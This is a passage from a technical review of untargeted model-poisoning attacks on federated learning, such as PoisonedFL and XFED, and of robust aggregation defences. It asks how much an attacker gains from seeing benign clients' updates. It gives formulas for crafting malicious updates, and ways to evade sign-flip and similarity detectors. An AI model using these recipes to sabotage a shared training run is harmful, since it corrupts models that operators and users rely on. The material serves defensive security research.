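$$u_{\text{mal}}^t = \lambda^t\, v^t \odot s,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, $v^t$ is a vector of length 1 with no negative entries, and $\lambda^t$ is the overall size. The direction $s$ contains no information about the data or the benign clients. It works because a model loses its accuracy when it moves far enough in almost any random direction.

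The attacker uses past global models only to set the size of its malicious update. To find $v^t$, it scales its last malicious update to the same length as the last aggregate $g$, subtracts it from $g$ and takes the absolute value of each entry. This gives a rough estimate of how strongly the benign clients changed each parameter. The overall size is $\lambda^t = c^t\lVert g\rVert$, with $c^t$ starting at 8.

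For example, suppose $s=(+1,-1)$, the fake clients last sent $(3,-4)$, and the aggregate was $(1,0)$. Scaled to length 1, the malicious update is $(0.6,-0.8)$. Subtracting it from the aggregate leaves $(0.4, 0.8)$, which scales to $v^t=(0.45, 0.89)$ at length 1. The fake clients next send $(3.6,-7.2)$.

An update eight times as long as the last aggregate may not stand out. Individual updates are usually much longer than their average because averaging partly cancels their noise. If the updates were only independent noise, a typical one would be about eleven times as long as the average of 120.

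The attacker also checks whether its updates are affecting the model. It takes the total change to the model over the last 50 rounds and counts how many coordinates have the same sign as $s$. If the server had rejected every malicious update, about half would match by chance. When the count is not significantly above half, at the 1 per cent level, the attacker multiplies $c^t$ by 0.7 but never lets it fall below 0.5. With a million parameters and independent signs, a match of 50.12 per cent is significant, so the attacker can detect even a slight influence.

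### PoisonedFL against attackers who see every benign update

Xie and colleagues added 240 fake clients to 1,200 genuine ones, so 16.7 per cent of all clients were malicious. The server sampled a tenth of the clients each round. They compared PoisonedFL with five attacks that received every benign update. Two of these, including Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tailored attack, were also given the aggregation rule. The table gives the percentage of wrong predictions for three of the five datasets and three of the eight defences.

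| Dataset | Defence | No attack | Worst of the five full-knowledge attacks | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Multi-Krum | 2.1 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 75.3 |
| MNIST | Trimmed mean | 2.1 | 6.8 | 11.3 | 88.7 |
| MNIST | FLAME | 2.9 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR10 | Multi-Krum | 34.8 | 45.0 | 34.8 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR10 | Trimmed mean | 34.7 | 53.5 | 67.7 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR10 | FLAME | 37.5 | 43.3 | 37.0 | 80.1 |
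| Purchase | Multi-Krum | 11.1 | 17.0 | 12.1 | 73.6 |
| Purchase | Trimmed mean | 8.4 | 70.0 | 35.1 | 53.9 |
| Purchase | FLAME | 12.3 | 22.5 | 12.0 | 28.1 |

PoisonedFL did more damage than every other attack in 32 of the 40 combinations of dataset and defence. In six more, PoisonedFL and at least one other attack each reduced the model to roughly random guessing. When Xie and colleagues varied the share of malicious clients on CIFAR10, 5 per cent was enough to break every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

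These results show that the older attacks make poor use of benign updates. The updates could still be useful, since an attacker who saw them could also run PoisonedFL and might find ways to improve it.

Results on the Purchase dataset under trimmed mean give some evidence that knowing the benign updates helps an attacker. Fang and colleagues' full-knowledge attack used those updates to choose its direction, while PoisonedFL used a random one. The full-knowledge attack caused a 70 per cent error rate, compared with 54 per cent for PoisonedFL, even though it moved the global model only about a tenth as far from its starting point.

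Past models also contribute less to PoisonedFL than its design suggests. In a separate test on CIFAR10, Xie and colleagues replaced the carefully chosen size of the malicious updates with a factor of 100,000. The attack worked about as well under median, trimmed mean and norm-bounding. Against those rules, a constant direction is apparently enough, so the attacker needs hardly any information. The size matters against defences that reject whole updates, such as Multi-Krum, where the oversized version did much worse.

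These experiments used a lenient version of Multi-Krum that kept as many updates as there were genuine clients, or about 120 of the 144 in a typical round. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's condition for Multi-Krum would allow at most 93. On Purchase, about a third of the malicious updates got through, making up roughly eight of the 120 kept, though a stricter selection might have excluded them. If each is eight times as long as the last aggregate, together they add a push half as long as that aggregate, in the same direction every round.

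*XFED*, the 2026 paper on compromised devices that do not communicate, independently tested PoisonedFL. On CIFAR10 with 50 clients, PoisonedFL lowered accuracy by 51 points under trimmed mean, close to the 55 points in the original paper. It lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points under Multi-Krum and 9 under FLAME, compared with 55 and 43 in the original paper. *XFED* attributes these smaller drops to PoisonedFL's sensitivity to its parameters and reports that the attack transfers badly to cross-silo learning. In a cross-device test on Purchase, PoisonedFL lowered accuracy by 41 points under Multi-Krum.

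The length of training may also matter. The cross-silo test on CIFAR10 lasted 255 rounds, while Xie and colleagues trained for 10,000. PoisonedFL uses the past 50 rounds to determine whether to reduce the size of its malicious updates, and its effect builds up over time. Two groups' results support the finding that a constant direction defeats trimmed mean, but the results against Multi-Krum and FLAME depend heavily on the setting.

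### Reconstructing data from past models

An attacker without data can also try to make some. Xie and colleagues used an existing method to reconstruct synthetic training examples from the global models of the first 40 rounds, when nobody attacked. A classifier trained on these examples misclassified 9.9 per cent of real images in MNIST and 24.7 per cent in FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Each fake client then trained on 50 synthetic examples and used the resulting updates in place of benign ones.

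Xie and colleagues also ran the same attacks with an attacker who knew every genuine update, which allows a direct comparison. The table shows the percentage of wrong predictions.

| Dataset | Rule | No attack | Fang, synthetic data | Fang, all benign updates | Min-Max, synthetic data | Min-Max, all benign updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Median | 4.7 | 4.7 | 8.4 | 4.8 | 8.5 |
| MNIST | Trimmed mean | 2.1 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
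| FashionMNIST | Median | 20.6 | 23.3 | 27.8 | 22.1 | 23.3 |
| FashionMNIST | Trimmed mean | 15.4 | 25.5 | 28.0 | 19.8 | 23.7 |

On MNIST, the synthetic examples were almost as useful as the real updates under trimmed mean but worthless under median. On FashionMNIST, the attacks kept about 40 to 80 per cent of their effect. Xie and colleagues chose these two datasets because they are easy to reconstruct, so an attacker would presumably do worse on more complicated data. The method also needs a run of clean rounds at the start, which an attacker would not get if training was already under attack when they joined.

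### Compromised clients that work alone

Each malicious client in *XFED* trains honestly on its own data to obtain its local model $w_k^t$ and then sends

$$w_{\text{mal}} = w_k^t - \mu\,\frac{w_k^t}{\lVert w_k^t\rVert}.$$

*XFED* calls $w_k^t$ an update, but its definitions make this the client's whole local model, not just the change made in this round. The attack therefore shrinks every weight towards zero in the same proportion. All clients start a round from the same global model, so their local models are nearly alike, and the attacking clients push in almost the same direction without communicating. That direction also changes little between rounds. If the software follows these definitions, the attack is consistent in much the same way as PoisonedFL, although *XFED* attributes its success mainly to how it chooses $\mu$.

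The client sets $\mu$ from past changes to the global model. For each parameter, it takes the median change and adds $\lambda$ times the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the changes from their median. The length of the resulting vector is $\mu$. Using medians keeps a few unusual rounds from distorting the estimate. For example, if a parameter changed by 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, the median is 0.3 and the median absolute deviation is 0.1. With $\lambda=4$, the value in the experiments, that parameter's entry in the vector is 0.7.

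*XFED* assumes that, after enough rounds, successive global models are about as far apart as benign local models are from each other. But an average of 50 independent updates varies about one-seventh as much as a single update, so a malicious client relying on this assumption would be too cautious. It could also be too aggressive while large changes from early rounds still dominate its record of global models.

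On CIFAR10, the attack lowered accuracy by 51 points under trimmed mean, 22 under Multi-Krum and 68 under FLAME. Fang and colleagues' attack, which used knowledge of the rule and all the compromised clients' updates, lowered it by 52 points under trimmed mean and 13 under Multi-Krum. Min-Max lowered it by 16, 21 and 28 points under the same three rules. None of the rival attackers saw any benign client's update, so these tests compare an isolated attacker with attackers who had partial knowledge, not full knowledge.

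### Shares of malicious clients in the comparisons

A comparison of attacks is fair only if the attacker controls the same share of clients in each. The experiments with FMPA and PoisonedFL meet this condition, but *XFED* leaves some doubt about whether its experiments do.

| Comparison | Malicious clients | Same share for all attacks | What the rivals knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 20% | Yes | Compromised clients' data; for *A Little Is Enough*, statistics of all updates |
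| Xie and colleagues | 240 fake and 1,200 genuine (16.7% of the total) | Yes | Every benign update; for two attacks, also the rule |
| *XFED* | 20% compromised, or 20% fake clients injected | Unclear | Compromised clients' updates; for Fang's attack, also the rule; MPAF and PoisonedFL only the global models |

If *XFED* adds 20 fake clients to 100 genuine ones, the fakes make up 16.7 per cent of the total. An attack that compromises 20 of the 100 controls 20 per cent of the total and leaves only 80 honest clients. The difference would put PoisonedFL and MPAF at a disadvantage, but it is probably too small to explain why the loss was 3.5 points when the original paper found 55.

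### Missed rounds and stale references

If the server sends the global model only to the clients it picks, the attacker's record has a gap for every round in which the server picks no fake clients. The chance of such a round is negligible in Xie and colleagues' experiments, where 240 of the 1,440 clients are fake and the server picks 144 per round.

An attacker who controls few clients sees far fewer past models. In the production study's setting, someone with three phones among 34,000 clients would typically receive only two models in a run of 500 rounds, and the difference between them would usually combine more than a hundred aggregates. That difference shows a long-term trend but not the last aggregate, which PoisonedFL uses to set the size of its malicious update. History-only attacks therefore don't solve the knowledge problem for an attacker with a tiny share of the clients, the kind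 that critics of full-knowledge tests consider realistic.

Isolated clients cannot pool the models they receive, which makes the gaps worse. In the cross-device tests in *XFED*, the server selects 1 per cent of clients per round, and the Purchase run lasts 500 rounds. A client that received the model only when selected would see about five models, which give four differences, each spanning roughly 100 rounds. *XFED* describes the server as sending every global model to all clients. This assumption matters more for its cross-device results than for its cross-silo results, where clients take part in every round.

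Zhang and colleagues found that all the attacks they tested, including FMPA, became weaker when the server sampled clients at random. They suggest this is because the attacker can't corrupt the model consistently, though missing models could also worsen FMPA's predictions. A reference is likely to be stale early in training, when the model changes fastest.

### Defences that track clients over time

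Attacks that rely on consistency leave a pattern that the server can look for if it can recognise the same client across rounds. FLDetector, an existing defence, instead looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent over time, on the grounds that an honest client always trains on the same data. PoisonedFL's updates are so consistent that FLDetector classified all the fake clients as benign.

Xie and colleagues therefore designed detectors for their own attack. One counts how often the signs in a client's updates change between rounds. Fake clients running PoisonedFL never change a sign, so the detector identified them accurately. The attacker can respond by reversing a random fraction of the signs each round and making those coordinates tiny, so the reversals barely affect the model. On CIFAR10, detection failed completely once the fraction exceeded about 8 per cent, and the attack still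 worked. Perhaps so few reversals are enough because honest clients also change few signs during the attack, as they keep trying to correct the same displacement.

A second detector looks for clients whose updates are unusually similar to one another. The attacker can evade it by adding a different random vector to the sizes in each fake client's update. Xie and colleagues also tried limiting how far the final model could be from the initial one. The model then made fewer errors, but the number remained high because the model had still moved in the attacker's direction.

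To evade the two detectors, the attacker has to know that they exist and how much randomness to add, whereas the attacker in the main experiments knows nothing about the defence. Both detectors accurately identified the fake clients in the original version of PoisonedFL, so a server that keeps such a detector secret might well stop the attack.

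## How much seeing the benign updates changes the measured damage

Much of the dispute over full-knowledge tests is about how much more accuracy a model loses when the attacker can see the benign updates, if the attacker's method, share of the clients and knowledge of the aggregation rule stay the same. Experiments can measure this difference, and two older studies did: Fang and colleagues in 2019 and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr in 2021. Both used small models and attacks that later work has improved on, so their figures are mainly of historical interest.

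### The 2021 comparison

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr come closer to varying only whether the attacker sees the benign updates. Their agr-updates attacker sees them and their agr-only attacker doesn't, but both know the aggregation rule and run the same attack tailored to it.

The table covers their experiments with iid data in which every client took part in every round. The attacker controlled 20 per cent of the clients, which was ten of 50 for CIFAR10, 16 of 80 for Purchase and 20 of 100 for MNIST. AlexNet and VGG11 are two standard image-recognition networks. Each cell gives the attack impact in percentage points, first for an attacker who sees the benign updates and then for one who doesn't.

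| Rule | CIFAR10, AlexNet | CIFAR10, VGG11 | Purchase | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 43.6 / 43.1 | 49.1 / 32.2 | 61.3 / 60.8 | 33.9 / 24.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 36.8 / 35.3 | 32.5 / 32.3 | 21.4 / 18.2 | 18.6 / 15.6 |
| Bulyan | 45.6 / 34.6 | 53.0 / 43.8 | 28.7 / 28.4 | 7.5 / 8.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 45.8 / 45.0 | 37.2 / 36.8 | 23.4 / 22.2 | 11.0 / 10.6 |
| Median | 40.9 / 39.1 | 34.5 / 30.9 | 11.0 / 14.1 | 4.4 / 4.1 |

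Seeing the benign updates added less than one point of damage in half of the 20 cases. The average increase was 3.0 points, and most of it came from four cases, two under Krum and two under Bulyan. In two cases the less informed attacker did more damage, most clearly under median on Purchase.

Some figures in the paper's text differ from those in its table, which is the source used here. For Krum on MNIST, when the attacker loses both the benign updates and knowledge of the aggregation rule, the impact falls from 39.2 to 27.0 in the text but from 33.9 to 25.3 in the table. More misleadingly, the introduction gives impacts of 45.6 and 44.5 for the new attacks on AlexNet "without any knowledge of the updates of benign clients". In the table, those are the results under Bulyan for attackers who do see the updates. Without them, the same attacks reached 34.6 and 41.1.

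### Krum results that hit the floor

Two of the four Krum results could not have shown a benefit from extra knowledge, because both attackers reduced the model to about chance accuracy. Chance is 10 per cent on CIFAR10 with AlexNet and 1 per cent on Purchase.

In both cases, the attackers controlled many more clients than they needed. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report that attackers who could not see the benign updates could still reduce Krum's accuracy to chance on either dataset with 5 per cent of the clients. On CIFAR10, that is two or three clients.

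Against Krum on VGG11, only the attacker with full knowledge reduced accuracy to chance, and the other left it at 27.4 per cent. On MNIST neither attacker reached chance, and final accuracy was 54.7 per cent with full knowledge and 64.5 per cent without it. Seeing the benign updates therefore lowered accuracy by a further 16.9 points on VGG11 and 9.8 points on MNIST. The 0.5-point gap on AlexNet is not evidence that the attacker's knowledge makes no difference against Krum, because both attacks reduced accuracy to about chance there, which left little room for a gap.

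### Why precise knowledge pays against Krum

Krum outputs a single update. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr argue that an attacker who sees all the benign updates can therefore fine-tune its own until Krum only just accepts it, and that update becomes the whole aggregate. The other rules combine many updates, including benign ones whose influence the attacker cannot remove, even if it sees them all. These benign updates dilute any improvement in the malicious update. With 50 clients, ten of them compromised, Multi-Krum averages at most 27 updates, so the malicious ones make up about 37 per cent of the result.

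Mistakes also reduce the damage more under Krum, because a malicious update that goes slightly too far is rejected and has no effect in that round. Suppose the largest shift that Krum will accept varies from round to round, with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of its average. An attacker with full knowledge can match the limit every time. One who knows only the average does best by aiming for about 84 per cent of that average. Krum then accepts the malicious update in 95 per cent of rounds, and the average shift is 79 per cent of what full knowledge allows.

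Overshooting the range of honest values does not weaken an attack on trimmed mean, so the attacker needs to know roughly where those values lie but not exactly where they end.

For ideal iid updates, the limit would hardly vary, and by the earlier calculation, relying on ten compromised clients would reduce the shift by only 4 per cent. The gap on VGG11 is much larger than that suggests. Real updates may vary less predictably than independent noise, or a slightly smaller shift may have been enough to let this model keep learning.

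### Bulyan, and a defence that needs no precision

Bulyan also averages, but full knowledge added 11.0 and 9.2 points of damage against it on CIFAR10. This may be because its first stage accepts or rejects whole updates, as Krum does. With 50 clients, ten of them compromised, Bulyan selects 30 updates and then averages only ten values for each parameter, so the damage depends heavily on whether the malicious copies are among those selected.

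But part of the gap comes from a poor choice of attack. Without the benign updates, the attack tailored to Bulyan did less damage than Min-Sum, which isn't tailored to any rule and reached 41.1 points on AlexNet and 46.6 on VGG11. An attacker who knows the rule can also run Min-Sum. If we compare the best attack available at each level of knowledge, the two gaps shrink to 4.5 and 6.4 points, and the average gain across all 20 cases falls from 3.0 to 2.1 points.

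At the other extreme, seeing the benign updates made almost no difference against a defence that Fang and colleagues proposed. The server aggregates the updates with and without each client's contribution, and discards the clients whose contributions make the model worse. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attacked a version built on trimmed mean by sending arbitrarily large vectors. Trimmed mean removes such vectors anyway, so leaving one out barely changes the aggregate, and the server cannot tell which clients to discard. As with a plain average, the attacker does not need to know the benign updates to choose these vectors. The attack's impact was the same with and without that knowledge in three of the four settings and differed by 0.3 points in the other.

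### How much of the difference is chance

Each figure in the 2021 table is an average of three training runs. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr started every run with new model parameters and a new division of the data among clients, so the two attackers faced different federations as well as having different knowledge. The table does not show how much the runs varied.

The next table gives some idea of the variation across the other attacks in the study. It compares the damage each attack did with and without seeing the benign updates, over the same 20 combinations of dataset, model and rule. A positive number means the attacker did more damage when it saw the updates.

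| Attack | Average gain | Largest gain | Largest loss | Cases where the less informed attacker did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored to the rule | 3.0 | 16.9 | −3.1 | 2 |
| Fang and colleagues | 1.4 | 13.2 | −6.2 | 3 |
| *A Little Is Enough* | 1.4 | 4.2 | −8.2 | 2 |
| Min-Max | −1.1 | 3.7 | −9.9 | 11 |
| Min-Sum | 0.6 | 5.6 | −9.2 | 5 |

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr mention "a few cases" in which an attacker who did not know the rule did slightly better without the benign updates, and they attribute these to randomness. For the last three attacks, this happened in 18 of the 60 cases, and in some of them the margin was not slight.

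Chance may not explain all of the reversals. The two largest, 9.9 points for Min-Max and 9.2 for Min-Sum, both occurred under trimmed mean on Purchase, which would be unlikely by chance alone. Neither attack is designed for trimmed mean, and both keep their malicious updates close enough to the benign ones to pass a distance filter, which trimmed mean does not have. A more accurate view of the benign updates therefore does not necessarily make these attacks more harmful.

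If Min-Max gained nothing from the benign updates and all its differences were chance, two three-run averages would typically differ by about 3.7 points. Sixteen of the 20 differences for the tailored attack are smaller than that. The other four, from 9.2 to 16.9 points, probably reflect a real advantage, though the two under Bulyan are smaller in the best-attack comparison. The difference for Krum on VGG11 is the most convincing, because the damage from the attack by Fang and colleagues also fell there without the benign updates, from 21.1 to 7.9 points.

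With this much variation, distinguishing a one-point advantage from chance would take about 160 runs per attacker. Giving both attackers the same starting model and data split would probably reduce that number considerably. The 2021 results rule out a large general advantage from seeing the benign updates, but they can't show whether the typical advantage is zero, one or two points.

### The earlier results of Fang and colleagues

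Fang and colleagues repeated each experiment 50 times and describe the variances as very small, so chance is less of a concern. They used 100 clients, 20 of them compromised, and an attacker who knew the aggregation rule. Their data was moderately non-iid, unlike the data in the 2021 comparison, because they divided the clients into one group per class and sent half of each class's examples to that class's group.

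The table gives the percentage of wrong predictions without an attack, then when the attacker has partial knowledge, then when the attacker has full knowledge. CH-MNIST contains images of tissue from patients with colorectal cancer, and the last dataset contains measurements of breast-tumour cells.

| Dataset and model | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 14 / 72 / 80 | 12 / 23 / 52 | 13 / 19 / 29 |
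| MNIST, neural network | 11 / 75 / 77 | 6 / 14 / 23 | 6 / 28 / 32 |
| FashionMNIST, neural network | 16 / 90 / 91 | 10 / 26 / 28 | 9 / 21 / 29 |
| CH-MNIST, neural network | 29 / 73 / 81 | 17 / 69 / 69 | 17 / 57 / 63 |
| Breast cancer, neural network | 3 / 17 / 17 | 2 / 14 / 15 | 3 / 17 / 18 |

Full knowledge never made the attack weaker, and it added 5.9 points on average. The largest gain by far was 29 points, for logistic regression under trimmed mean. In most cases, though, the attack did most of its damage with partial knowledge alone. On CH-MNIST, the partial-knowledge attack on trimmed mean raised the error rate from 17 to 69 per cent, and full knowledge did not raise it further.

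The pattern across aggregation rules is the reverse of the 2021 pattern. Full knowledge increased the damage by an average of 3.8 points against Krum, 5.8 against median and 8.2 against trimmed mean. The way the attacks work may explain this.

Against trimmed mean, the partial-knowledge attacker sometimes pushes a parameter the wrong way. In Fang and colleagues' tests of a neural network on MNIST, with a fifth of clients compromised, the attacker estimated the direction correctly for 72 per cent of parameters with 50 clients and 76 per cent with 100. If every parameter mattered equally, getting 76 per cent right and 24 per cent wrong would leave a net push 52 per cent as strong as the full-knowledge attacker's. The strongest 2021 attack on trimmed mean for CIFAR10 uses the standard deviation as its direction, so it avoids this error.

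Against Krum, the halving search that Fang and colleagues use can leave almost half of the permitted change unused, even when the attacker sees everything. Exact information therefore adds little to such a coarse search, whereas the finer search from 2021 can exploit it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the damage from the same coarse attack on VGG11 fell by 13.2 points without the benign updates.

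How the data is distributed among clients may also matter. In a smaller experiment, Fang and colleagues distributed 6,000 MNIST images among the clients at random, which makes the data iid. With logistic regression, full knowledge added 4 points under Krum, 5 under trimmed mean and 2 under median, compared with 8, 29 and 10 points in the main experiment. But each client also had only a tenth as many images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data distribution.

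The measured value of seeing the benign updates can also depend on which version of the model is scored. When Fang and colleagues scored the neural network on MNIST by its best version instead of its last, the error rate under median fell from 28 to 11 per cent for the partial-knowledge attack but stayed at 32 per cent for the full-knowledge attack. The gap between the two attacks therefore grew from 4 to 21 percentage points. Under trimmed mean, it shrank from 9 to 6. Which gap is relevant depends on which version the operator would deploy.

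### Experiments since then

Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2024 for centered clipping, which in their version limits the length of updates as norm-bounding does. The attacker knows the limit and keeps its malicious update just within it.

The experiments covered four shares of compromised clients, from 2 to 20 per cent, on FashionMNIST and CIFAR10 with iid data. With the limit set at 10, seeing the benign updates increased the damage by about one point of accuracy on average, with individual differences ranging from 4 points less damage to 7 points more. The attack builds on a single honest update, which can be chosen at random. If it was chosen that way here, the attackers with and without access to the benign updates were statistically alike, because with iid data an honest update from a compromised client is as good as one from a benign client. Most of the differences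 would then be due to chance.

In their backdoor experiments on FashionMNIST, they tested the attack against MDAM, which keeps the most tightly packed group of running averages. With 20 per cent of clients compromised and momentum set to 0.9, the backdoor worked 99 per cent of the time with the benign updates and 68 per cent without them. At three other momentum settings, the difference was −4, 1 and 11 points. Because the advantage mostly disappears at neighbouring settings, it is weak evidence that seeing the benign updates helps the attacker.

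No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to keep the untargeted attack and the aggregation rule fixed and change only whether the attacker sees the benign updates. The closest in design is *Find a Scapegoat* (2025), which defines a full-knowledge and a partial-knowledge attacker who differ only in access to benign clients' gradients. Neither knows the aggregation rule. But its attacks are a form of membership inference, which tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, so it measures a different kind of harm.

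*On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* also defines several levels of attacker knowledge, for systems in which clients add random noise to their updates for privacy. The attack method changes with the level, so differences in damage between these attackers would reflect the method as well as the information. An attacker who doesn't know how many benign clients there are trains its local models to make more errors. One who knows the number can train an estimate of the honest model and scale its own upload to outweigh the benign clients. An attacker who intercepts the benign updates sees them only after the clients have added noise.

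Other recent work mostly assumes a single level of attacker knowledge. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) tests its defence against four attacks that all use the honest clients' updates, including one in which every malicious client copies a particular honest client. *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning* (2025) also gives its attacker the honest gradients. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) gives its attacker only partial knowledge, and the attacker begins crafting malicious updates as soon as it has updates from two compromised clients. For ideal iid data, two honest updates would allow about 70 per cent of the shift possible with full knowledge, but nobody seems to have tested how much damage this attack would do if the attacker could see the rest of the honest updates.

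## When benign updates are hard to guess

In most of the experiments where seeing the benign updates helped the attacker little, all clients had similar data and took part in every round. Both conditions make the benign updates easy to estimate. The estimate may be worse if clients' data differ, if the server samples only a few compromised clients in a round, or if clients add noise to their updates for privacy.

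### Handwriting from 3,400 people

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also ran their 2021 comparison on FEMNIST. Each of its 3,400 clients has one person's handwritten digits and letters, in 62 classes. The average client has 227 images, with a standard deviation of 89. A fifth of all clients are compromised. The server picks 60 clients per round, so these results reflect client sampling as well as non-iid data.

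The table gives the attack impact in percentage points, first for an attacker who sees the benign updates and then for one who doesn't. Of the three attacks, only the tailored one uses the aggregation rule.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack (%) | Tailored attack | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 69.3 | 30.0 / 2.9 | 0.1 / 1.1 | 9.8 / 8.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 86.6 | 78.8 / 57.1 | 79.5 / 79.5 | 61.7 / 61.4 |
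| Bulyan | 86.1 | 41.0 / 40.5 | 20.1 / 18.7 | 40.0 / 30.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 86.7 | 24.3 / 20.1 | 29.7 / 24.7 | 26.8 / 25.2 |
| Median | 77.1 | 30.2 / 18.2 | 26.7 / 19.8 | 17.1 / 16.6 |

Seeing the benign updates helped the attacker roughly four times as much on FEMNIST as on iid data. It added 13.1 points to the tailored attack on average, compared with 3.0 on iid data. With the best attack available at each level of knowledge, the average gain was 7.5 points, compared with 2.1.

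The gain varied greatly between rules. Under Multi-Krum, Min-Max leaves the model with 7.1 per cent accuracy whether or not the attacker can see the benign updates. Accuracy that low cannot fall much further, so the tie does not show that the two attackers are equally capable. The gaps under Bulyan and trimmed mean are small enough to be chance, since each figure is again an average of three runs.

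Lack of information appears to weaken the attack more in the paper's text than in its table. For an attacker who knows neither the benign updates nor the aggregation rule, the text reports an impact of 1.9 points under Krum and 55.3 under Multi-Krum, while the best attacks in the table reach 8.0 and 79.5.

### Why Krum's limit becomes unpredictable

An attacker facing Krum shifts its update as far as it can without Krum rejecting it, and non-iid data probably makes that limit vary more between rounds. When clients have different handwriting and different numbers of images, some honest updates are much closer to the average than others, and the malicious update has to be more central than all of them to be selected.

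For a rough estimate of how much this matters, suppose a round has 60 clients, 12 of them compromised. Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its 46 nearest neighbours. For a malicious update, 11 of these neighbours are identical copies and 35 are benign. Suppose also that a typical benign update has a squared distance of 1 from the average, and that benign updates deviate from the average independently.

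If the most central benign update has a squared distance of 0.5, its score is about $46\times1.5=69$, and the malicious update can be up to 0.99 from the average. If the squared distance is 0.1 instead, the score is about 51, and the limit falls to 0.67. Only an attacker who sees the benign updates knows which limit applies in a given round.

Differences between clients may also explain why Min-Max fails against Krum but nearly destroys the model under Multi-Krum. A few unusual writers make Min-Max's distance limit very loose, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr point out that Krum can easily discard the resulting updates.

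Under Multi-Krum, however, the number of neighbours counted in each score falls as the server removes selected updates from the pool. In the last of up to 33 runs, only 28 updates remain and Krum counts 14 neighbours. If the server hasn't yet selected any of the 12 malicious copies, 11 of each copy's 14 neighbours are other copies at distance zero. The server can therefore select malicious updates in later runs even if it selected none in the early ones, and it then averages them in at their full size.

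Under median, an attacker can overshoot the limit without penalty, so uncertainty about the limit cannot explain the drop from 30.2 to 18.2 points. The drop more likely happens because the attacker misjudges the direction of some parameters. Two of the three perturbation directions depend on the sign of the benign average, which an attacker can get wrong if its clients are not typical.

### Typical and unusual compromised clients

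If the attacker compromises clients at random, their honest updates are a random sample of all clients' updates, even when the data is non-iid. Differences between clients increase the error in the attacker's estimate of the average, but they also increase how far a malicious update can be from the average without standing out. The two increases are roughly proportional.

The estimate is much worse if the compromised clients have something in common. Suppose 70 per cent of clients would raise a parameter by 1 and the other 30 per cent would lower it by 1, so the honest average is 0.4. An attacker whose clients all belong to the minority estimates −1, however many clients it controls. To oppose that estimate, the attacker pushes the parameter up, which is the direction the parameter was already moving. Someone who hijacks an app that is popular in only one country might well get a sample like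 this.

Non-iid data can make attacks more damaging even when it makes benign updates harder to estimate. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr divided MNIST and Purchase among clients in increasingly unequal ways and tested attackers with partial knowledge against Multi-Krum and median. Every attack had more impact as the clients' data became less alike. Fang and colleagues found that the error rate under attack also rose on MNIST with trimmed mean and median, although it fluctuated with Krum. They suggest that more varied local models leave more room for an attack. The error rate without an attack rose too, so poisoning did not cause all of the increase.

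### Ten clients out of fifty

To study client sampling on iid data, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr repeated their CIFAR10 experiments but had the server pick only ten of the 50 clients each round. The attacker still controlled ten of the 50 clients. The table shows the impact of the tailored attack when the attacker knows the benign updates and when it doesn't.

| Rule | AlexNet | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|
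| Krum | 34.0 / 15.8 | 26.3 / 12.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 22.2 / 14.4 | 13.2 / 9.4 |
| Bulyan | 28.8 / 27.9 | 18.8 / 17.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 14.0 / 9.8 | 8.7 / 8.1 |
| Median | 20.3 / 16.4 | 11.2 / 10.7 |

Sampling gives an attacker fewer chances to submit updates and can also leave it with less information. Comparing these results with the experiments in which all 50 clients took part helps separate the two effects. Across the five rules and both networks, an attacker who saw the benign updates caused an average loss of 41.9 points when all clients took part and 19.8 points with sampling. The attacker had the same knowledge in both cases, so the 22-point difference comes from the sampling itself.

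Without the benign updates, the loss under sampling fell further, to 14.3 points. Not having them therefore reduced the damage by about 5.5 points, only slightly more than the 4.6 points when all clients took part. Because attacks were weaker overall under sampling, however, the reduction rose from 11 to 28 per cent of the damage done by an attacker who had the updates.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute the weaker attacks to rounds in which the server picks very few compromised clients. In this experiment, it would pick none in about 8 per cent of rounds and only one in about 27 per cent of rounds. When it picks only one, an attacker who uses only the honest updates of compromised clients picked in that round has a single update. One update has no spread, so the standard-deviation direction is zero, and Min-Max has no pair of updates from which to calculate a distance limit.

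The earlier noise model for iid data gives an idea of how much this weakens an attack on Krum. The table shows the largest shift Krum would accept, in standard deviations per coordinate, assuming the server expects two malicious updates among the ten.

| Compromised clients picked | Share of rounds | All benign updates | Honest updates of picked clients only | Honest updates of all ten compromised clients |
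|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.05 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 34% | 1.23 | 0.95 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 22% | 1.46 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 8% | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.70 |

Most of the disadvantage disappears if the attacker also computes honest updates for the compromised clients that the server did not pick for the round. The 2021 paper gives the attacker one honest update per malicious client but doesn't say whether this includes the clients that were not picked. If it leaves them out, the fall from 34.0 to 15.8 points under Krum overstates how much a well-organised attacker would lose.

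Combining the clients' data requires communication, which *XFED* argues is a serious obstacle because firewalls may detect the traffic and a central command server is a single point of failure. The attacker could reduce the traffic by copying the datasets once, before the attack begins, but would still need to send the current model to wherever it keeps the copies.

### When the sample favours the attacker

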